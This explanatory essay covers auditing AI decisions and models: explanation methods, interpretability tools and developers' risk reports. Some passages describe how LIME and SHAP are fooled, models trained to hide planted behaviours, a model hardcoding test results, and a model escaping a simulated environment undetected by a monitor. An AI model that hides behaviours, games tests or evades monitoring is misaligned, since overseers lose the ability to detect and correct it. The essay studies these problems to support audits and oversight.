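|---|---|---|
| Moves | +10 | +15 |
| Rent | +8 | +36 |
| Months in job | +6 | −1 |
| Missing documents | +4 | +8 |
| Years of correct claims | −6 | −12 |
| Total | +22 | +46 |

The main reason for Ana's score changes from her house moves in the first column to her rent in the second. Her two months in the job count against her in the first column and slightly in her favour in the second. Both columns are correct, because two months is less than most people have worked but more than nothing. The average is the better comparison for a letter, because nobody submits a blank claim, but a department that wanted to play down the role of house moves could defend using a blank claim instead.

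In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 84% of whom had encountered explanation methods that disagreed about the same prediction. The researchers compared six methods on four datasets and found that they frequently disagreed about which inputs mattered most. When the researchers showed data scientists conflicting explanations, most used rules of thumb to choose between them.

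Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough for people to follow directly, without a separate explanation method. This would remove errors from approximating a complicated model, but Ana's model is already that simple and the two columns still disagree. An organisation also needs to commit to a method and comparison before it makes any decisions, and state them in its public documentation, so that it can't choose whichever account suits it in a given case.

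Counterfactuals give the organisation even more room to choose its explanation. All five in Ana's table are true, but the department could make the delay look like her fault by mentioning only the missing document. If it mentioned only her seven months in a job, she would have nothing to dispute and could only wait.

Developers can also manipulate the search itself. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Dylan Slack and colleagues trained models on data about loans and violent crime so that the search found changes of similar size for different groups. An auditor who ran this ordinary search would have thought the models were fair. But when the researchers altered the inputs slightly, in a way only the developer would know, the search found changes up to 20 times smaller for some groups.

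Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan proposed in 2020 that software generate several counterfactuals that differ from one another, and let users rule out changes they can't make. Ana's letter gives two for this reason. Showing all five would be more complete, but she would have to work out which mattered. A reasonable compromise is to put the useful ones in the letter and keep the full list on file for her adviser or an appeal tribunal.

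An explanation can also hide what an auditor is looking for. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues used records of 6,172 American defendants to build a model that classified people as high-risk purely by race. LIME and SHAP both correctly ranked race first. Both methods query the model with invented variations of a real case, many of which don't look like real people. The researchers then added a component that recognised these variations and switched to a harmless rule based on an irrelevant feature. Real defendants still got a result based on race, but the irrelevant feature now came first in most of the explanations. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

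Later researchers have proposed making the invented cases more realistic, so that a model can't easily tell them apart from real ones. An auditor can also ignore the explanation and compare the system's real decisions with the rule it supposedly follows. Because the CJEU insists on the procedure "actually applied", someone in Ana's position would have a strong argument that a disguised explanation is unlawful, but she would need a regulator with access to the real model to prove it.

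An explanation can be accurate and still not reveal discrimination, even when nobody intends to deceive. None of Ana's five facts mentions nationality, but people who have recently arrived in a country may move house more often and have a shorter record of claims, so the tool could treat migrants worse. The Dutch student-finance agency's three rules looked just as neutral.

### One letter among many

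The letter tells Ana why her claim was flagged, and she can use those reasons to get it corrected, which is what she most needs. But even a perfect explanation of her score wouldn't show whether the tool works, because the reasons would be the same if nearly all the tool's flags were right or nearly all were wrong.

Collecting more letters doesn't solve the problem either. In the earlier example, the tool was more likely to flag an honest non-citizen than an honest citizen, but most of the honest people it flagged were citizens. A welfare charity that gathered all their letters might therefore conclude that citizens had the most to complain about. To discover that the tool flagged honest non-citizens at a higher rate, the charity would also need to know how many people in each group never got a letter.

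## Turning model internals into evidence an auditor can use

LIME and SHAP only query a model from outside, and a developer can build a model that fools them. An auditor with white-box access can examine what the model computes, but must first make sense of many numbers. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its 26 layers produces about 2,300 numbers, called activations, for every token, so a 100-token letter produces about six million.

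Researchers mainly use four methods to turn activations into something readable. For example, an auditor might apply them to the city's benefits chatbot while it answers a question about appeal deadlines.

### Four ways to read activations

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a mixture of a few standard patterns, called features. If *a* is the list of activations, then:

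*a* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a feature's fixed pattern, each *f* is how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a constant. There may be tens of thousands of features. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping nearly every *f* at zero, which is what "sparse" means. On the word "deadline", perhaps a few dozen features are active, and number 412 is the strongest. A person or, often, another language model looks up the passages on which feature 412 is strongest, finds that they all concern time limits, and labels the feature "time limits".

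The label shows that the chatbot's activations on this question resemble its activations on other texts about time limits. The auditor still has to prove that the chatbot used feature 412 to produce its answer and that the label is right, since the feature may also respond to sell-by dates. The mixture of features also only approximates the activations, and it may leave out what she was looking for.

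The model's last step converts the final layer's activations into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The logit lens applies this same step to an earlier layer's activations. After "You must appeal within one", the auditor might find that "week" has the highest score at layer 12, although the chatbot goes on to write "month".

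This shows which words the activations point towards at that layer. It doesn't show that the chatbot nearly gave the wrong deadline, because later layers can still change the output and the reading may be noise. Anthropic's newer Jacobian lens estimates how each layer's activations influence later ones, averaged over many texts, but it is also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and filtering out spurious words. An auditor who receives such a reading should ask what was removed from it.

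Steering changes the activations and watches the output. The auditor averages the activations on a set of honest answers and subtracts the average on dishonest ones, which gives her a direction *v*. She then adds some of it while the chatbot is running:

new activations = old activations + strength × *v*

If the answers change, she has shown that this direction can influence what the chatbot writes, which neither a label nor the logit lens can show. She still needs evidence that the direction means what she thinks it means, and that the chatbot relies on it when nobody is interfering. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that models steered towards "honesty" often confessed to faults they didn't have.

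The last method uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether the chatbot is treating the user as a foreigner. Its answers are hypotheses, but they are the easiest of the four kinds of evidence to over-trust because they are plain sentences that read like findings. A language model can write a plausible answer from very little information, so the auditor has to show that the answer changes when the activations do and that it correctly predicts something about the chatbot's behaviour.

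### Evidence from the wrong case

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) tested what happens when the writer of an audit report gets these four kinds of evidence. The writer was a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. It had to read a passage from a law or policy and report who must do what, citing evidence for each finding. The 60 passages came from 11 documents, including the EU's AI Act and China's rules on recommendation algorithms.

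Qwen wrote ten reports on every passage, 600 in all. It always had the passage and the same instructions, and only the additional evidence changed:

- In one condition there was no additional evidence.
- In another, Qwen got "surface" evidence: the five sentences with the most audit-related words, such as "risk" or "provider".
- Four conditions each used one internal method, and a fifth used sparse autoencoder labels that no human had reviewed.
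- One condition combined all four internal methods.
- A hybrid condition combined the surface evidence with all four internal methods.
- A shuffled condition used all four internal methods, but with evidence from a different passage.

The internal evidence came from Gemma 2 2B as it processed the passages. Five human reviewers wrote reference answers before seeing any reports, then scored 240 reports from four of the conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except for misuse, which measures how far a report reads too much into internal evidence or relies on irrelevant items.

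| Evidence | Correct | Grounded in the passage | Useful | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled internal | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With internal evidence instead of surface evidence, Qwen cited 10.13 items per report rather than 3.87. The reports looked better documented, but they tied their claims less closely to the words of the passage. Their grounding score fell from 4.52 to 3.25 and was lower in 53 of the 60 cases.

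Part of that fall probably came from the lack of ready-made quotations, which the surface package supplied and the internal package didn't. When Qwen had the hybrid package, which combined the two, grounding was practically unchanged at 4.50 and usefulness rose slightly. However, the hybrid package held about 23 items on average, compared with three in the surface package, so the gain may have come from having more material of any kind. The reviewers also didn't score the reports that Qwen wrote from the passage alone, so the experiment can't show whether internal evidence was better than no added evidence.

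In the shuffled condition, nobody told Qwen that its evidence belonged to another passage. It still cited 9.65 items per report and used 96% of the irrelevant autoencoder labels, slightly more than the 93% it used when the labels came from the right passage. Of the 60 reports, 39 scored 4, meaning largely correct, because Qwen could find the answer by reading the passage. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. One of the 39 was about the AI Act's right to an explanation, the right Ana may have to wait for. It gave a plausible account of the main obligation but cited internal evidence that had nothing to do with the passage.

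Without the shuffled control, a reader who saw a correct conclusion next to ten citations would naturally assume that the citations supported it. The control shows that Qwen could produce much the same combination when its internal evidence couldn't support anything. Shuffling the internal evidence lowered correctness by about a point, which is too little for a reader to notice from one report.

The misuse scores are less informative than they look. All 60 reports with only surface evidence scored 1 because they had no internal evidence to misuse, and all 60 shuffled reports scored 5 because any use of evidence from the wrong passage is a misuse. The figure of 39 is also somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers scoring the same reports gave the same mark for correctness only 48% of the time, though they were within a point of each other 91% of the time. None of the shuffled reports scored 5 for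 correctness, so a stricter reviewer could have lowered the 39 considerably.

For one of the four internal methods, Yoo turned the autoencoder labels into sentences instead of using a real activation oracle. Anyone who treated agreement between a label and a description as confirmation would therefore have counted the same evidence twice.

Yoo also checked whether Gemma used anything like what the reports cited. The check, called activation patching, needs two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, one might state that a company must keep records, and the other that it may. The experimenter copies the activations at one location from the original prompt into the altered one, then measures how far the model's preference for the correct answer returns:

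recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

A recovery of 0 means the copied activations made no difference, and 1 means they restored the preference completely. On questions about whether a rule was binding, recovery at the last token of the prompt was 0.20 at layer 7 and 0.14 at layer 8, above the threshold of 0.09 based on random locations. On questions about who had authority, no location passed the threshold. The main run used only six pairs of prompts for each kind of question, and the effect disappeared when Yoo framed the prompt differently. The effect probably reflected only Gemma's preparation to select an answer. The reports, meanwhile, repeatedly cited broad labels such as "transparency" and "accountability".

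It is uncertain how far this applies to real audits. The writer was a small model, and Yoo didn't test whether a human auditor or a stronger model would have noticed the mismatch. The task also left little room for internal evidence to help, because the best evidence of what a law requires is the law itself. An auditor checking a chatbot for a hidden habit has no such text to consult.

### Finding problems that someone has planted

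Sheshadri and colleagues tested that harder case. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one additional tool, and ended each attempt with ten guesses about what was wrong. An attempt succeeded if any of the guesses was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

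| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs internals? | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer that the agent began | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to model internals. They worked because a second model supplied many varied prompts, and without those prompts they did no better than ordinary chat.

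The internal tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only the milder training in concealment. On models with the stronger training in concealment, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. This is worrying for auditors, who are likely to need internal tools most when a model hides its behaviour well.

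Some gains were much larger than the averages suggest. One model was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, and with chat alone the agent discovered this in only one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which brought up features about AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the tools that needed no access to the model's internals.

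Often the agent had the right evidence and still missed the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The autoencoder produced a good clue, a feature about the format of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never looked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". A human auditor with a list of feature labels would face the same difficulty, because it is much easier to confirm a suspicion from such a list than to form one.

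These results come mainly from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe auditing games played by human auditors. In one from 2025, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective. In another, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

Internal evidence is probably most valuable when a developer claims that something is absent from a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. An auditor who only asked those models questions could easily have passed them, because a model may give the same answer whether the knowledge has been removed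 or hidden.

### How readable are individual neurons?

Shone and Dunlap worked with individual neurons, the processing units of a network, rather than autoencoder features. Until recently, many researchers would have advised against this, because early studies had found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, most famously one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. If so, reading neurons one at a time is of little use, and an auditor needs something like a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts.

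In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread that evidence. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

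Cammarata thinks that most of the apparently unrelated jobs are offshoots of a single one. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines, which someone else might count as two jobs. The percentage should be published with its definition, just as a "hallucination rate" should.

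Other work supports parts of his case. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as autoencoder features do. In November, Cammarata and four colleagues published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They gave written descriptions of neurons to a second model, which predicted whether each neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but this is a fairly easy test because even a vague description is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from random text. In a harder test, the second model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching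 the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates that neuron doesn't mention John, so an auditor who relied on it would not know that the neuron adds the word.

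Critics doubt that any of this makes whole models understandable. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a blog post by inneratom-ai, measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so an auditor would have more to read in a larger model even if every neuron were readable.

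Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because a person can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Two leading research teams have meanwhile given up full understanding as their immediate aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's turn to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on particular safety problems and measuring the results. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). If the neuron results hold up, an auditor could do without the autoencoder and the errors it introduces, but she would still have to prove that a neuron matters to the behaviour she is investigating.

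### A model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This evidence about how a model reaches its answers seems to need no technical interpretation, and a welfare adviser could read it easily.

A year ago there was good reason to rely on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explained that reading this reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching the model's actions and outputs alone. The paper behind that post, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) added a theoretical argument. Difficult tasks require working memory for intermediate results, and in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of dependent steps has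 to pass through the written text. A model therefore shouldn't be able to carry out a complicated plan without writing some of it down.

That argument still holds for long enough tasks, but models can now do much more before they reach the limit. In December 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reported that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

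Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when a tester tells them to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He sees this as a reason to develop methods that inspect activations directly.

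Relying only on what a model does is unsafe. In AISI's tests, a monitor saw a model's actions but not its reasoning while the model tried to escape a simulated restricted environment. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the testers used a version without safeguards. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still describes monitors that review both actions and reasoning as a core approach.

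A model's written reasoning can give an auditor good grounds to suspect a problem, but it is much weaker evidence that there is no problem. If the benefits chatbot writes "this person has a foreign name, so a short answer will do", the auditor has an excellent lead. If its reasoning never mentions names, she has learned little, because the chatbot could still shorten an answer based on a name without writing that down. She can check whether names affect the answers by sending the same question under two names and comparing the results.

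### From an internal finding to an audit finding

Suppose she has that suspicion about the city's chatbot, and a sparse autoencoder shows a feature labelled "immigration" that is active on questions signed with foreign-sounding names. So far she knows only that the names affect the chatbot's activations. She can follow a few working rules to turn this into evidence that a city official or a claimant could use.

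She pairs the internal finding with a test of the chatbot's behaviour, sending 500 questions about refused claims twice each and changing only the name. The chatbot mentions the right to appeal in 90% of its answers when the name is local and 78% when it is foreign. That difference matters to claimants whatever the feature turns out to mean.

To test the cause, she switches the feature off and sends the questions again. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 3. She also checks that it shrank because people with foreign names got better answers, not because everyone else got worse ones.

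**The test needs a control.** She switches off 20 other features of similar strength, one at a time, and the gap stays between 10 and 13 points. If it had shrunk every time, she would have learned only that tampering with the chatbot changes its answers. She also applies Yoo's control to the report, by giving its drafter the internal evidence from an unrelated question. If the draft comes out much the same, the real internal evidence contributed little, and she should leave it out.

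**State the caveat in words.** A footnote about "feature 7,301 (autointerp label)" would warn nobody. She could write:

> When we changed only the name on a question, the chatbot left out the right to appeal in 22 of every 100 answers for foreign-sounding names and 10 of every 100 for other names. Switching off one pattern inside the model, which we call the "immigration" pattern, removed most of the difference, while switching off other patterns did not. The "immigration" pattern may also respond to other things. We tested only version 3 of the chatbot, and only in English.

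A claimant needs only the first sentence, and a charity could check it without access to the model. The sentences about the pattern are for the supplier, who has to fix the fault, and for a regulator, who has to judge whether the supplier fixed the cause or just trained the chatbot to mention appeals more often.

The internal and behavioural evidence won't always agree. If the auditor had found the feature but no gap in the answers, she should report that she found no difference in treatment, and test again after the next update. If she had found the gap but no feature to explain it, the finding would stand, because people with foreign names would still be less likely to be told they could appeal.

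## What goes wrong when engineers interpret their own systems for outsiders

The auditor who tested the city's chatbot could run her own experiments, but she still needed its engineers to tell her whether a filter had rewritten some of the answers, or whether colleagues had already found the "immigration" label to be wrong. Engineers also know things nobody wrote down, such as which tests they abandoned and which fault they worked around without finding its cause. Without their help, an outsider could easily spend weeks investigating a strange result that came from a broken test.

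When METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, Anthropic gave it the questions from an internal staff survey, examples of the model's mistakes and details of its internal monitoring. METR judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that some of this was meaningful evidence of lower risk. It also learned from Anthropic that the risk report had miscounted one of the survey answers, an error nobody could have found from the published text.

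People who know a system well can still explain it badly. They may forget what outsiders don't know, trust their own tools too much, misjudge how AI affects their own work, or want a particular answer. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a rule about conflicts of interest won't keep an engineer with no stake in the result from misreading a chart.

### Forgetting what outsiders don't know

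Suppose an engineer tells a regulator, "We held back 10% of claims for testing." To another engineer, this suggests that the test claims came from the same offices and the same year as the training claims, so the score may not hold next year. The regulator learns only that there was a separate test. The engineer hasn't hidden anything, and it probably never occurred to her that she needed to explain this limitation.

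In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long beginners would take over an unfamiliar task, such as using a mobile phone. The people with the most expertise made the worst predictions, because they underestimated how much beginners would struggle. Techniques for correcting this bias had little effect on the experts. People with moderate experience may be better judges, so a colleague who joined the team six months ago might be a better first reader of an explanation for outsiders than the person who designed the system.

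Telling engineers to "write for a general audience" is therefore unlikely to be enough. They already think they are doing it.

### Trusting familiar tools

Engineers often look at a model through software that summarises its behaviour in charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Harmanpreet Kaur, Harsha Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists understood two such tools. These were SHAP, a feature-attribution method, and a generalised additive model, which is simple enough to draw as one graph per input.

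The researchers interviewed six data scientists about the problems they met in their work. They then planted similar problems in a dataset about people's incomes and watched 11 data scientists explore it with one of the tools. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. This made it look as if people earned unusually well at 38. A participant who understood the chart should have suspected the data, but some accepted suspicious patterns like this one or thought up reasons for them. Some also trusted a tool because it was publicly available, although they couldn't say what its charts showed.

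In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe the charts. One of them explaining the income model to a regulator might have reported that people earn most at 38 and shown a professional-looking graph as evidence.

Later work gives little reason to think better tools have solved this. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed in 2022 mostly used rules of thumb when explanation methods disagreed. In the AuditBench experiments, an AI agent investigated, and it too failed to use good clues.

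### Misjudging what AI does for their own work

AI developers increasingly have to report how much AI speeds up their own research, because a model that can improve AI by itself could create serious risks. The obvious way to measure the speedup is to ask the researchers.

Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR tested how well people can judge this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers, who had an average of about five years' experience on the software projects in the study and supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

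Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The outside economists and machine-learning researchers METR asked were even further off, predicting time savings of nearly 40%.

METR's earlier finding of a slowdown is out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, programmers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, with an uncertainty range of 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), programmers now also run several AI agents at once, which makes their work hard to time, and METR is changing how it studies the question.

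It is much less clear that people have become better at estimating the benefit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reported that 16 staff estimated their own productivity gains at anywhere from 30% to 700%. Differences between their jobs probably don't explain so wide a range. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that by October, staff who voted in informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, while most of METR's team estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice its earlier rate.

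Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. A 24-week research project might consist of 12 weeks of programming and 12 weeks of waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, it takes one week, and the whole project takes 13. The project is then only about 1.8 times faster, even though the researcher is 12 times faster at the part she thinks of as her work.

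Counting output avoids relying on opinion, but it can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. More code may mean more progress, or it may mean that AI uses more lines for the same job and that people now write programs they would once have skipped.

Outsiders shouldn't simply discount what staff tell them. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI) that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The staff seem to have been right that a large acceleration was happening, even if their polls were a poor measure of its size.

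### Wanting a particular answer

A developer that finds its model dangerous may have to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards. Its engineers may own shares, and they have usually spent months on the model. These interests can affect a report even if nobody lies, because someone has to choose which results to double-check and which comparison to put first.

The best evidence on how people report on their own products comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The flaws in method that reviewers usually check for didn't explain the difference. AI developers' reports may well have a similar bias, though nobody has measured it as carefully.

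An AI company wants regulators to believe its models are safe and investors to believe they are extraordinarily capable, so the same engineers may have a reason to understate a model's abilities to regulators and overstate them to investors.

### Sixteen answers in February 2026

All four problems are relevant to the Risk Report that Anthropic published in February 2026. The company argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It concentrated on AI research, which it knew best and regarded as an early sign of what might happen in other fields. It reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't take over an entry-level researcher's job at Anthropic, it was unlikely to automate dangerous research elsewhere.

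Anthropic's automated tests could no longer settle this because its models already did too well on most of them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

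Five people first chose something else, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant.

| | "Unlikely" (under 50%) | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After Anthropic's follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |

In the Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. It had mentioned the five in the model's system card, explaining that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But only its correspondence with METR showed that one of them had never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". If so, Anthropic counted that person as a "no" without having their answer to the question.

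METR called this a significant issue in its original review, published in May. It proposed a more accurate summary, that "one participant did not directly answer the question" and that the other 15, after the follow-up, thought the chance was below 50%.

The second half of that correction matters more than the first, because someone who saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have given the same answer as someone who saw no chance. The published sentence would have been accurate even if all 15 had thought the danger was quite likely. As METR observed, the answers to this question alone were consistent with a risk anywhere between 0% and 50%, so they are a poor basis for calling the risk "very low".

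The sample was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would still include none of them about 19% of the time. METR treated the sample size as a minor issue, and it would have mattered less if each answer had been more informative.

The follow-up could also have introduced a bias, because Anthropic checked only the answers that implied more risk. Suppose 40 of 100 staff think a threshold has been met and 60 don't, but one in ten of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Then 42 people report that it has been met (36 who think so and six who don't). If the company contacts only those 42, it corrects the six mistakes and ends up with 36. It never finds the four people who think the threshold has been met but ticked the wrong box, so the total is four too low even though every correction is honest.

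METR also worried that staff might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The wording may have encouraged staff to give reassuring answers. The survey's introduction described it as a main input for "ruling out or in" the company's next safety level for AI research, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". In the Risk Report, Anthropic then left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements staff had considered, so its finding appeared to cover larger improvements than the survey did. The omission matters because a model that can't do the job after a modest improvement might manage it after a large one.

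METR also disputed the step from the survey to the conclusion, because AI could speed up research enormously without replacing researchers entirely, for example by doing all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. It also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, although it thought this was probably correct.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only the original report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion from evidence that couldn't support it, so checking only whether the conclusion was true would not have revealed the problem.

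METR published two versions of its review. The updated version allowed for revisions METR expected Anthropic to make, which were to state clearly that one person never directly answered and to restore the word "modest". METR recommended the original version to readers because it assessed the report as Anthropic first supplied it. Anthropic could have vetoed either version, but it allowed both and redacted nothing. METR wants to remove this veto power from future reviews.

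### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By its next report, Anthropic had changed the threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a policy in force since July 2026 sets two conditions. The capabilities of Anthropic's models must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the speedup. This is easier to check than whether AI could hypothetically replace an employee, but a great deal now depends on whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above two.

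Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August had a public version and a private one, which METR read. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private figures were less clear-cut, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

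The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it would have been just as true if the figure had been 1.2. It also left out the uncertainty, which mattered most because readers wanted to know whether the company might already have crossed its own threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast, and a journalist could hardly have concluded anything else from the public wording.

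METR reached a noticeably different conclusion after reading the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has a real reason to keep some figures private, because they could show competitors how to move faster. It gave the same reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But the company probably wouldn't have revealed any secret by writing, "Our best estimate is just under two, and the true figure could be higher."

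Readers also needed to know what baseline the doubling was measured against. Benzinga's summary compared the pace of research with what it would be without AI, whereas the policy compares it with the pace in the fastest earlier period. These comparisons can produce different results. For example, if other problems had slowed research down and AI then doubled its speed, the company would be going twice as fast as it would without AI but less than twice as fast as in its best earlier period.

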